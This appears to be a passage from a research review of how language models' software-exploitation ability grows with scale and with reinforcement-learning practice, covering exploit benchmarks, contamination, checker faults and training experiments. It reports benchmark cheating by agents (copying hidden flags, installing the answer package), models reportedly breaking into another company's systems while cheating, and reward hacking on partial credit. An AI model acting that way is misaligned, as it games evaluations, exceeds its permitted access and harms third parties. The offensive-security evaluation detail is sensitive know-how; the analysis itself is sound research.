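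ExploitBench checks intermediate steps, so it records early progress that a count of complete exploits would hide. Of the eight public models, four rarely got past triggering the flaw, while the other four often gained limited memory access inside the sandbox.

### Answers the model may have seen

*MiST* (2026) points out that security benchmarks often use the same public records as training data. *MiST* trained a model on security text and removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples to avoid overlap with its tests. In a large collection, even that small percentage can amount to more records than a benchmark contains.

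Memorisation can look like an effect of scale, because larger models tend to retain more of their training data. It can also look like an effect of self-training, because developers draw practice tasks from OSS-Fuzz, the source of CyberGym's flaws and many of ExploitGym's. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes doing this for its own model. Unless the developer first removes the test flaws and closely related ones, the model may practise on flaws later used to test it.

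The clearest signs of memorisation come from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), because contestants publish their solutions. Lee, Bae and Yun tested GPT-4.1 and two other models, all old by late 2026, on NYU CTF Bench and in five live competitions with unpublished problems. Performance was 14.4% on the benchmark and 6.3% in the competitions. The live problems may have been harder, so this comparison alone doesn't establish memorisation.

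They also told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the problem. The number of solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This drop is consistent with the models having recalled old solutions, but the instruction may also have discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge, and the difference is only 14 solutions.

Looking up the answer during the test is easier to prove. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and its logs contained 71 attempts at cheating. In 63 of these, it copied the hidden string from an outside source. Once, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a security benchmark.

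For CyberGym, Wang, Shi and colleagues compared four models' success rates on flaws disclosed before and after the end of each model's training data, and found no significant difference for any of them. But each model solved only 4 to 11 of the later flaws, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones. The result is also weak evidence about recent models, which solve several times as many tasks.

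ExploitBench makes direct copying harder. Its checker changes memory addresses and secret values between rounds, and an attack must work in every round. An audit found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit that way. A model could still recall a published method and work out the new addresses. Lee and Brumley think the models did draw on known techniques, much as a human expert would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

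Recall is unlikely to explain at least one case. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee on a Mythos Preview exploit that followed a plan he had once discussed privately with another expert. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information on the technique.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) explains that statistical tests for contamination detect patterns across a whole benchmark and cannot determine whether a particular solution was contaminated. A log of the agent's actions can show whether it earned the result, though a copied answer is easier to identify from a log than the source of a model's idea.

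### The wrong flaw and the wrong verdict

Real software usually contains more than one flaw, and an agent may find an easier one than the test intended. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 secret strings, 157 of them using the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them using the intended flaw. Mythos Preview's lead is 8% when all captures are counted and 31% when only those using the intended flaw are.

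The intended-flaw count gives a fairer comparison because every model faces the same task, but it leaves out a real ability to find another way in. Wang and colleagues saw agents search the source code for new flaws after deciding that the given one was unusable. The broader count includes such successes, but it may also include cases where an agent remembered a published flaw in an old version of the program.

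That count depends on a model's judgement of each transcript. Two experts checked a sample and reached 58 definite verdicts. One judge model agreed with all 58, and the other agreed with 56. The second judge's two errors both gave credit for an unrelated flaw. Only the second judge assessed the Mythos Preview runs, so that score may be slightly too high, but not by nearly enough to explain the lead over weaker models.

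CyberGym has no such judge. Its before-and-after check assumes that the two versions of a program differ only in the flaw under test. Xiaomi criticises this assumption. If the patch is incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the checker rejects it. If the newer version also contains an unrelated repair, the checker may accept an input that triggers the wrong flaw. Xiaomi also calls many of the descriptions too broad or wrong.

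Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, judged the materials inconsistent in 338 of the 1,507 tasks, or 22.4%. In 110 of these, the description and the patch both pointed to a different flaw from the one that caused the original crash. In a full run they examined, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, passed 85.3% of the tasks, but only 78.8% when Ding and Wu required evidence that it had hit the right flaw.

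One task concerned a flaw in how HarfBuzz, a program for laying out text, reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3 triggered a different flaw in another part of the font reader, but it passed because the newer version of HarfBuzz fixed that flaw too. The checker also seems to reject some correct inputs. Of 149 final inputs that failed because they crashed both versions, Ding and Wu judged that 20 had triggered the intended flaw in the older one.

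A language model made most of these judgements, and nobody has independently validated its verdicts on which flaw each input hit, so the exact figures may change. They still support Xiaomi's main criticism, and they suggest that a difference of a few points between two high-scoring models on CyberGym is weak evidence about the effect of either scale or training.

Xiaomi prefers to compare each crash with the original crash report. This gives consistent verdicts but could reject some correct inputs, because one flaw can cause different crashes. Among the 1,187 passing inputs that Ding and Wu judged correct, about a third did not fully match the original crash in type and location and needed a closer look. Xiaomi's comparison is less strict than theirs, so it would probably reject fewer correct inputs.

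Xiaomi overstates another complaint when it says that CyberGym restricts agents to reading source code by withholding the compiled program. The agents can submit inputs to the running program and see the output, and Wang, Shi and colleagues saw some of them build the program themselves. The agents do lack a convenient way to inspect the supplied program while it runs, which is a real handicap but a smaller one than Xiaomi describes.

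### Harness, budget and willingness

The harness can raise or lower a model's score even when the model itself is unchanged. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley added prompts that urged a model to submit its work, keep going or wrap up. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited memory access on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Giving two models identical instructions can therefore still put one at a disadvantage.

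Similar scores can also hide differences in which tasks were solved. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses on CyberGym, and each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks. Together they solved 18.4%. Some of that increase must come from making four attempts instead of one, so the harnesses may differ less than the combined figure suggests.

Extra reasoning can change which model scores higher. On a subset of 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning effort, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 17.7% to 19.3% with extra reasoning.

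A time limit lowers some models' scores more than others'. In ExploitGym runs of up to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. The benchmark's usual two-hour limit therefore understates the gap between them. Practice on long tasks may be what enables a model to use the extra time, and if so, a short limit would also hide part of the effect of self-training.

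Any unit used to set a test budget favours some models over others. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit penalises models on slow servers and that a cost limit penalises expensive ones. They instead allow 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use. But the models they tested differed about threefold in how much text they produced per turn, and larger models usually need more computation for each token. Models given the same number of turns can therefore use very different amounts of computation, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. Reporting each model's success rate at several budgets would be more informative.

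Scores are also comparable only if models get the same number of attempts. ExploitBench credits a model with anything it achieves in three runs, whereas ExploitGym allows a single attempt. Mythos Preview exploited a typical flaw among the 18 in two of its three runs. ExploitBench's headline figure is therefore closer to a measure of coverage than of reliability, and the dispute over reinforcement learning depends on that distinction.

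Models sometimes fail exploitation tests for reasons that have little to do with ability. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 on 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable, and it averaged 14 minutes per task against 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Post-training can make a model more cautious or quicker to give up, which can lower its score without reducing its skill.

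### Flaws that nobody had reported

If a model is tested on a previously unknown flaw, like the one Heelan used, it can't have memorised the answer, though it may still have memorised the techniques. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues had relied on such flaws to test the model because the public exploit benchmarks were too easy for it. They describe the evidence from these tests as qualitative.

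Discoveries of this kind are hard to turn into a controlled comparison. Two models that search freely will find different flaws, and nobody knows how many there were to find or how difficult each one was. Wang, Shi and colleagues came fairly close by running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the same 431 projects. They confirmed 7 unknown flaws from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5, but only four were in common, so the models had still mostly solved different problems. A flaw also needed only to cause a crash to count, so the comparison did not test exploitation. The experiment is hard to repeat because maintainers repair the flaws and the reports enter later training data.

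A compromise is to test all models on the same flaws, disclosed after their training data ends, so that none can have been trained on reports of the attacks. SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), does this with 12 exploits reported since January 2026. But the score is the total simulated money stolen, so with only 12 exploits, one or two contracts holding large sums can decide how the models rank. Such a test also goes out of date as soon as a developer trains a model on newer data.

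### Which tests still separate the best models

CyberGym was close to saturation by late 2026. The best models in the original study solved about a fifth of its tasks, but GLM-5.3 passes 85.3%. It passes 90.0% of the tasks in which Ding and Wu found no inconsistency. The remaining tasks are a mix of hard and faulty ones, so the benchmark can still separate weak models from strong ones but is of little use for ranking the strongest.

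Another problem with the older CTF suites is that their solutions have been published. Epoch AI's July 2026 list of tests that show what the strongest models can do includes ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks, but not NYU CTF Bench or Cybench. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can both consistently take over one of those networks completely, so success on that network no longer distinguishes the two models.

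ExploitBench and ExploitGym left the most room for higher scores when their results appeared in May 2026. In the common harness, Mythos Preview failed to reach code execution on 23 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. It succeeded on only 157 of ExploitGym's 898, and all the runs together, including the six-hour ones, solved 239. Mythos Preview's ExploitGym score is hard to interpret because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has a working exploit for every task. Stronger models have appeared since, so the May scores no longer show the best that models can do.

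## Experiments that train a model of fixed size

If a developer trains a model further and tests it before and after in the same harness, scale cannot explain the change in its score. Several teams ran such experiments on security tasks in 2025 and 2026, and most reported large gains.

An experiment tests self-training only if the model trains on its own checked attempts. A model that improves by training on others' attempts may have learned its skill from them. Most of the published experiments used other models' attempts, often with some human help.

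### Practice on its own attempts

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) provide the clearest case of strict self-training in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They had Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, practise recovering hidden strings by finding weaknesses in ciphers. A program generated 5,000 training puzzles with random keys, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model could write and run Python code up to four times per puzzle. RL rewarded it for finding the correct string, with smaller rewards for things like writing code that ran without errors.

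The model improved a great deal, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain. The introduction says pass@8 rose from 35% to 88%. The results put the untrained model at 10% on the full test of 50 puzzles, and say that two versions of the training each raised the score on the easy puzzles by 80 percentage points. That is possible only if the model started at 20% or below on those puzzles.

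Those two versions also gave the model hints during training. The version without hints, the only one of the three that is pure self-training, had a slightly lower pass@8 but solved more puzzles in at least five of eight attempts. Muzsai and colleagues preferred it for that reason.

Part of what the model learned was how to use its tools. At first it often wrote valid code and then made up an answer without running the code. The share of answers in the required format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 training steps. The share of puzzles solved during training rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run of about 250 steps, so better formatting probably doesn't account for all of that gain.

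The team trained the model only on easy puzzles. On harder ones, it found the right string so rarely that it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead of solving the puzzles. Partial credit can help a model that never succeeds, as the theory predicts, but here the model could earn it without getting closer to an answer. None of the training puzzles required control over a running program, so the study provides little direct evidence about exploitation.

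In August 2025, OpenAI used similar training to estimate the worst that someone could do with its open model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes training the model to solve CTF challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of cybersecurity risk. Few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or computing power, so this is reasonable evidence that CTF practice could not turn gpt-oss into a much stronger attacker. Other models might improve more, since one that started out more capable would have had more successes to learn from.

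### A planner trained in two stages

*Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation with self-training. It trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, to serve only as a planner. The planner wrote a short plan of where to look in the source code and what kind of input to try, and a second model, whose parameters never changed, carried out the plan.

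The planner first learned from strategies in runs of Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. It then trained with RL on its own plans, with GPT-5.4 mini carrying them out and the CyberGym checker scoring the results. The team used 260 CyberGym tasks for training and 200 others for testing, with up to eight attempts per task. Replacing the untrained planner with the trained one raised the share of crashes reproduced from 45% to 60% with GPT-5.4 mini, from 72.5% to 84.5% with GPT-5.5, and from 58.5% to 71% with Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Training therefore improved the planner's results even with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, which it had not worked with in training.

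However, the untrained planner is a weak baseline. GPT-5.4 mini reached 53% without a separate planner, just by revising its own approach after each failure. Compared with that method, the trained planner added 7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini, 7.5 for GPT-5.5 and 4 for GLM-5.1. With 200 test tasks, differences of that size could partly be due to chance.

Training the planner also helped little unless it could see notes on earlier failures. Without these notes, GPT-5.4 mini solved 91 tasks with the trained planner, compared with 85 in eight independent attempts with no planner. The planner may have learned more about how to respond to failure than about where flaws tend to be.

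Du and colleagues compare a planner that had neither stage of training with one that had both, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from imitating Claude Code and Codex. They also split the benchmark by task, so a vulnerability in the test set may be in a program that the planner had already worked on in training, which would make the test somewhat easier.

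### Lessons from other models

In 2025 two related projects trained the same three models on other models' output. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built 658 CTF challenges from a public archive and had two large open models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt them. The researchers kept 486 successful attempts, which covered 274 of the challenges, and trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reproduce those attempts. Cyber-Zero, an earlier project with the same lead author, used 9,464 transcripts that models had written without access to a real environment, so no checker could confirm that the attacks worked.

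The table gives pass@1 across three CTF suites with 323 tasks in all.

| Model size | Before training | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Cyber-Zero did better than CTF-Dojo at every model size, but it used 19 times as many transcripts. The 32-billion-parameter model did nearly as well when trained on CTF-Dojo's checked attempts, and it gained more from them than the two smaller models did.

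About half of the extra tasks the largest model solved came from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, where its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. Its score also rose from 4.7% to 10.4% on the university-level NYU CTF Bench, and from 5% to 17.5% on Cybench, a gain of five tasks.

Despite the paper's title, very few of the attempts used for training involve exploiting programs. The collection contained 163 challenges that called for an attack on a compiled program, and the two teachers solved 20 of them. They solved 141 cryptography challenges.

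The scores suggest that the students did more than copy better models. After training on Qwen3-Coder's attempts alone, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 29.4% on the three suites. Qwen3-Coder itself averaged 24.5%, only slightly above the untrained model. A student can overtake its teacher because it trains only on the successful attempts. The examples may also have brought out ability that the student already had. Zhuo and colleagues could have tested this by training the model on its own solutions, but they did not. Before training, it solved 17.2% of the training challenges, or about 113 of them.

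### Lessons from people

Another reason the students could do better than their teachers is that the teachers had hints when they produced the training transcripts. For 150 of the challenges, Zhuo and colleagues showed the teachers write-ups by human contestants. With these hints available, the share of the full collection that Qwen3-Coder solved rose from 23.9% to 32.5%, and DeepSeek-V3-0324's share rose from 30.4% to 33.9%. The team removed the write-ups from the transcripts before training, but a teacher that had read one would still have followed its approach, so some of what the students learned came originally from people.

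*Pentest-R1* (2025) used human knowledge more openly, training its model first on more than 500 multi-step walkthroughs of real attacks and then with RL in a CTF environment. The model solved 15.0% of Cybench's tasks without guidance and 24.2% of those in AutoPenBench, which tests breaking into simulated systems. The team found that both stages were necessary for these results, which suggests that the model needed the walkthroughs before it could benefit much from practice.

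In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco (2026) argue that good data can make up for a small model. They collected published exploits for more than 4,500 known vulnerabilities, had a stronger model rewrite them more clearly, and trained Qwen3-8B on the rewritten exploits. They conclude that data quality, structured supervision and evaluation design "can be as critical as model scale".

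For each test vulnerability, the model wrote a summary and a program, and GPT-5.2 marked them out of 26 by comparing them with a published exploit. Nobody ran the programs, so the score does not measure whether the exploits work. A program could earn some of the marks without working, because they were for documentation, clear logic and avoiding side effects.

On 46 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the trained model's average total score rose from 6.58 to 9.38. The largest part of the increase was for avoiding harmful side effects, which rose from 1.93 to 2.80 out of 4. Targeting accuracy, which measures whether the program attacks the right flaw in the right way, rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. On 22 path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, the average total score fell from 13.53 to 10.18. GPT-5 scored lowest of the 17 untrained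 models on the remote-code flaws, below the 8-billion-parameter model, which makes it hard to believe that the score measures exploitation skill.

The comparison cannot support the claim about size either. To test it, Chen and colleagues would have needed to train one model on both the original and the cleaned-up data, and train models of several sizes on the same data. They trained only the smallest model and compared it with larger ones that had not been trained this way. Even without this training, the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 10.44, higher than the trained model with 8 billion.

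### Feyospace-v1

*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which is also one of the most recent. An independent team of seven people trained three open Qwen models on the same 164,269 transcripts. About a sixth of the transcripts came from ordinary programming tasks and the rest from security and hardware tasks. Stronger models produced the transcripts, some with help from human experts, and the team used automatic tests and a further review to choose which to keep. The team did not use RL, so this was not self-training.

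The team tested each model before and after training on the whole of CyberGym and on a pool of three CTF suites.

| Starting model | Parameters, total / active | CyberGym before | CyberGym after | CTF before | CTF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 / 3 billion | 9.8% | 51.3% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 / 27 billion | 54.5% | 63.2% | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 / 10 billion | 29.1% | 50.1% | 28.3% | 40.1% |

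The average gain was 23.8 points on CyberGym and 10.5 on the CTF suites. The team measured these gains itself, but the CyberGym gains for the first and third models are much too large for flaws in the checker to explain.

The 41-point gain of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is hard to interpret because the model's starting score is strangely low. Before training, it solved a third of the CTF problems but less than a tenth of the CyberGym tasks. It may have lacked the knowledge to reproduce crashes in real software, or it may have been bad at working through a long task in this harness. In the second case, training mostly taught it to handle such tasks better.

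Li and colleagues read the complete records of 200 tasks to investigate the change. The untrained model submitted more than one input on 49 of them and more than ten on 20. After training, those numbers fell to 7 and 2. They concluded that the model had learned to work out a suitable input before submitting it. The drop in submissions makes it unlikely that the trained model just guessed until the checker accepted something. It is about equally consistent with new knowledge about software flaws and with better working habits.

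Before this training, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher on CyberGym than either of the other two models, which are older, did after training on 164,269 transcripts of security and coding work. The reason could be that Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-27B better general training, or that it uses more parameters for each token. It uses all 27 billion of its parameters, while the other two use 3 billion and 10 billion.

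The training tasks may also overlap with the test tasks. The team built nearly 70,000 training tasks from public records of vulnerabilities, and CyberGym's vulnerabilities are public too. For the ordinary programming tasks, they removed every code repository that appears in a public benchmark, but they don't mention doing this for the tasks built from vulnerability records. They also used 200 CyberGym tasks to monitor progress while developing the models, and included those tasks in the final scores. Either problem could account for a good part of Qwen3.8-27B's 8.7-point gain, though probably not for a gain of 20 or 40 points.

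### Does training in coding carry over?

Li and colleagues report evidence against a simple version of the idea that exploitation comes with general coding skill, in which a model that gets better at coding also gets better at security tasks. They tested two models that other developers had made, both from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solves 19.7% of NYU CTF Bench. Ornith 1.5 solves 23.4%, while Nex-N2-mini solves only 4.8%.

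Ornith improved by about seven problems, which could be chance, but the drop for Nex-N2-mini is far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that coding-oriented training does not reliably carry over to CTF problems, and that the result depends on whether the training data teaches security reasoning. Their own training raised a similar model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 21.3% to 28.2% on the same test.

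The scores are stronger evidence for the conclusion than for the explanation. Two models from different developers differ in many ways besides how much security reasoning they were trained on. Nex-N2-mini may have learned habits that suit another harness, so it could have kept security skills that this harness didn't reveal. Li and colleagues' training mixed coding with security from the start, so it can't show what training on coding alone would have done. Testing the explanation would require training one copy of a model on only the coding transcripts and another on only the security transcripts, then giving both the same coding and security tests.

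The result is evidence against the strongest version of the general-skill answer, which holds that any training that improves a model's coding also improves its attacks. A weaker version could still be true, in which a model needs both programming skill and some exposure to security problems.

### How far the exploit training got

All the gains in the table are on reproducing crashes and solving CTF problems. The team also ran the three trained models on ExploitBench. None reached the fourth of the benchmark's five levels, which requires reading and writing memory outside V8's sandbox, and none could run code of its choice. These models included one that training had improved from 10% to 51% at reproducing crashes.

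Li and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters and 6 billion active, on only the exploit-writing part of their data. Before this training, the model could trigger flaws in V8 but never got further. Afterwards, it gained limited memory access inside the sandbox on two flaws. It showed eight of the 16 capabilities that ExploitBench checks on each flaw, but did not escape the sandbox on either.

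The team also reports that the share of all capabilities shown rose from 12.96% to 19.05%. ExploitBench has 41 flaws with 16 capabilities each, or 656 in total, so the model showed 85 capabilities before training and 125 after. The two flaws on which it got furthest can account for at most 16 of the 40 it gained, so at least 24 came from the other flaws, where it never got past reaching and triggering the bug. Most of the measured improvement from exploit training was therefore in the steps before exploitation.

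The teachers had trouble with these tasks too. Within the team's budget, no model they could use reliably completed exploits alone, including their main teacher for exploit writing, the Chinese open model Kimi K3. For a set of 55 V8 flaws, a human expert supplied a missing step whenever the teacher got stuck, 3.6 times per flaw on average. Even with this help, the team got working exploits for only 32 of the flaws. The student therefore learned partly from a person, but still managed only the early stages on the test.

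This experiment used one model and one round of training, so a longer or better-designed effort might get further. Li and colleagues have since moved to a model with about 300 billion parameters. They say that early runs have produced complete exploits in several cases, but they call those results preliminary. If the results hold up, they could be due to the model's larger size, the exploit training, or both. Separating the two effects will require running the same test on the larger model without the exploit training.

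### What newer open models changed

General-purpose open models have overtaken the specially trained ones. In Li and colleagues' harness, DeepSeek-V4 Flash reproduced 70.7% of CyberGym's crashes, GLM-5.3 80.6% and Kimi K3 82.9%, all well above the 63.2% of the best Feyospace model. The exact figures depend on the set-up, and GLM-5.3 did somewhat better in the run that Ding and Wu examined, but all three models clearly rank above the Feyospace ones.

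The change since 2025 is just as clear on the older tests. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 10.4% of NYU CTF Bench after CTF-Dojo training and 13.5% after Cyber-Zero training. A year later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a similar total size but only 3 billion active parameters, solved 21.3% before Li and colleagues had trained it. It had a newer harness and no limit on the number of turns, while the 2025 models were limited to 40, so some of the improvement is due to the test conditions. The rest came from changes Alibaba made between the two generations.

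Not all of that should be credited to pretraining. An "untrained" starting model in a 2026 experiment has probably already had a great deal of checked practice, perhaps some of it in security, as with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. The experiments measure only what further training adds, which may be less than practice contributed overall.

Worst-case studies go out of date for the same reason. OpenAI tested what training could do to one model, gpt-oss, in the summer of 2025. Anyone training a model to attack software now can start with a much stronger open model and needs less training to reach the same level.

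### How much of the gain is borrowed

A model of fixed size can improve substantially at CTF puzzles through its own practice. The cryptographic study shows this for a small model on easy puzzles. The gains are larger for crash reproduction, but they come from teacher models or, in the case of *Mastermind*, from a mixture of teacher models and practice. The Feyospace models all score well below Kimi K3's 82.9% on CyberGym, as one would expect if they had learned part of what stronger models know.

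A model's size may also limit how much it can learn from a stronger model's reasoning. Li and colleagues report that detailed reasoning from mid-level teachers helped small students, while the short, compressed reasoning of the strongest teachers did not reliably help students below roughly 300 billion parameters. They think such reasoning leaves out steps that a smaller model can't fill in. They give no scores for this, so it is more a reasonable conjecture than a finding.

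For crash reproduction, training on a teacher's successes was probably convenient rather than necessary. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved nearly 10% of CyberGym's tasks before training. If it had that chance on every task, about 81% of groups of 16 attempts would include a success for RL to learn from. The true share would be lower because some tasks are much harder than others, but RL would still have plenty of successes to learn from. A team could have trained one copy of the model on its own successes and another on a teacher's, then compared them to measure what the teacher added.

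Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, however, had no full exploits of its own to train on. Li and colleagues are now applying RL to the three Feyospace models, which have already learned from teachers. Any exploits these models produce will depend partly on what they learned from those teachers, even if they find the last steps themselves.

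## Comparisons across model sizes

A clean test of model size would compare several models that differ only in size, with the same training data, post-training and harness. The Codex models of 2021 came close to this for writing short Python functions. For exploitation, the closest match is probably a pair of models that Xiaomi released in 2026, though they also differ in ways other than size.

Early comparisons did much less to isolate the effect of model size. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave ten language models public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, and the other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open ones, exploited none. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much GPT-4's size, training data and post-training each contributed to this gap, because the company has not published any of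 them in detail. The open models also came from other developers, who used different data and methods. Because nine models scored zero, the test could not show whether the larger ones among them came any closer to succeeding than the smaller ones.

Small models have improved since then, though mostly at the steps before exploitation. Xiaomi trained a nine-billion-parameter model that scored 47% on the company's own crash reproduction test. Li and colleagues trained a model with six billion active parameters on exploit writing, and it got as far as limited memory access in V8. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of Xiaomi's pair, has 15 billion active parameters and 310 billion in total, and it did complete some exploits.

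### Two sizes in one training programme

Xiaomi put MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash through the same programme of RL. The two models share a basic design but had different pretraining.

| | Pro | Flash | Pro divided by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion | 3.3 |
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion | 2.8 |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion | 0.6 |
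| Tokens in the text-only stage | 27 trillion | 26 trillion | 1.0 |
| Cost of RL, million dollars | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

A common estimate of the computing operations used in pretraining is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. For Pro this gives $6 \times 42 \times 10^{9} \times 30 \times 10^{12}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and for Flash about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$. So Pro had only about 1.75 times Flash's pretraining compute, although it uses nearly three times as many parameters for each token.

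That figure may understate Pro's advantage on software tasks. Both models trained first on text alone and then on a mixture that included images, video and audio. The second stage used 22 trillion tokens for Flash and only three trillion for Pro. If Flash learned little about software in that stage, it is fairer to compare the text stage alone, where Pro used about 2.9 times as much compute. The later data also included some material on code, so Pro's true advantage probably lies between the two figures.

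Before RL, both models went through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on data that included many records of agents carrying out tasks. Both were then briefly trained on worked examples. The "before" scores below therefore come from models that had already learned a good deal about working as agents.

In each RL step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. Xiaomi's system dropped any task on which all 16 attempts had the same result. Both models went through the same programme, but because of this filter, each learned from tasks near the limit of its own ability. Pro's tasks were presumably harder.

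Xiaomi tracked both models on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. RL raised the score of the larger model, Pro, from 58.4 to 72.6 and that of the smaller model, Flash, from 48.7 to 65.7. On this test, RL made more difference than the gap in size between the two models, since Flash after RL scored 7.3 points higher than Pro before RL.

The gap between the two models was not very large, and a rough calculation shows how much the result depends on that. Before RL, Pro led by 9.7 points with 1.75 times the compute. If each further factor of 1.75 added another 9.7 points, Flash would have needed about 2.7 times its pretraining compute to match the 17 points it gained from RL. With the text-only ratio of 2.9, it would have needed about 6.5 times. Two models are far too few to fit a trend, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that a smaller model could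 not have overtaken one with 100 times its compute through RL.

RL took little compute by comparison. Each step trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, so the 30 steps on Xiaomi's timeline come to roughly 100 billion, about a third of one per cent of Pro's pretraining tokens. Each token takes more compute in RL because the model first has to generate it, and for Pro, generation took about as much compute as training. Even so, achieving the same gain through pretraining would almost certainly have taken far more compute.

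Zhao and colleagues found that larger models gained more from practice, among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest of the three models trained on CTF-Dojo's attempts also gained the most. Between Pro and Flash, the smaller model, Flash, gained more points, but RL multiplied their odds of success (successes divided by failures) by almost the same amount, 1.9 for Pro and 2.0 for Flash. Flash already solved almost half the tasks before RL, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. Size may matter less to learning once a model can already solve that many.

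### Where the larger model keeps its lead

Xiaomi reports security scores for the finished models. The last column of the table compares their odds of success, which makes gaps on easy and hard tests easier to compare.

| Test | What it measures | Pro | Flash | Pro's odds divided by Flash's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 26.5 | 26.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 71.9 | 67.9 | 1.2 |
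| CyberGym | Crash reproduction | 94.0 | 95.1 | 0.8 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's own security test | 80.2 | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproducing complex flaws from bug reports | 66.3 | 47.5 | 2.2 |
| ExploitBench | Steps towards control of V8 | 47.9 | 25.3 | 2.7 |
| ExploitGym | Unauthorised code execution | 17.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Pro and Flash are about equally good at reproducing crashes on CyberGym, but Pro is about three times as successful on ExploitGym. Xiaomi corrected CyberGym's faulty tasks before running it, so its CyberGym scores are not comparable with other developers', but the comparison between Pro and Flash is still fair.

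One explanation is that practice closes the gap between model sizes only on the skills the models practise. All the security tasks in Xiaomi's RL were crash reproduction, and none required an exploit. Pro's lead on the exploit tests would then be an advantage of size that practice had not yet removed. SEC Bench Pro fits this explanation less well, because Pro leads by almost 19 points there even though the tasks also involve reproducing flaws.

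Another explanation is that easy tests hide differences in ability. This must partly explain the similar scores on CyberGym, where both models fail only about one task in 20. It can't be the full explanation, because the models also score almost the same on ProgramBench, which is hard for both.

The length of the task may also contribute to Pro's lead. In the simplified model of an exploit with 20 equally difficult steps, a success rate of 6.0% corresponds to about 87% reliability per step, and 17.8% to about 92%, so a modest advantage at each step would be enough to produce the lead. But ProgramBench involves long work too, so exploitation probably draws on something else that Pro has more of, such as knowledge of how memory and compilers behave.

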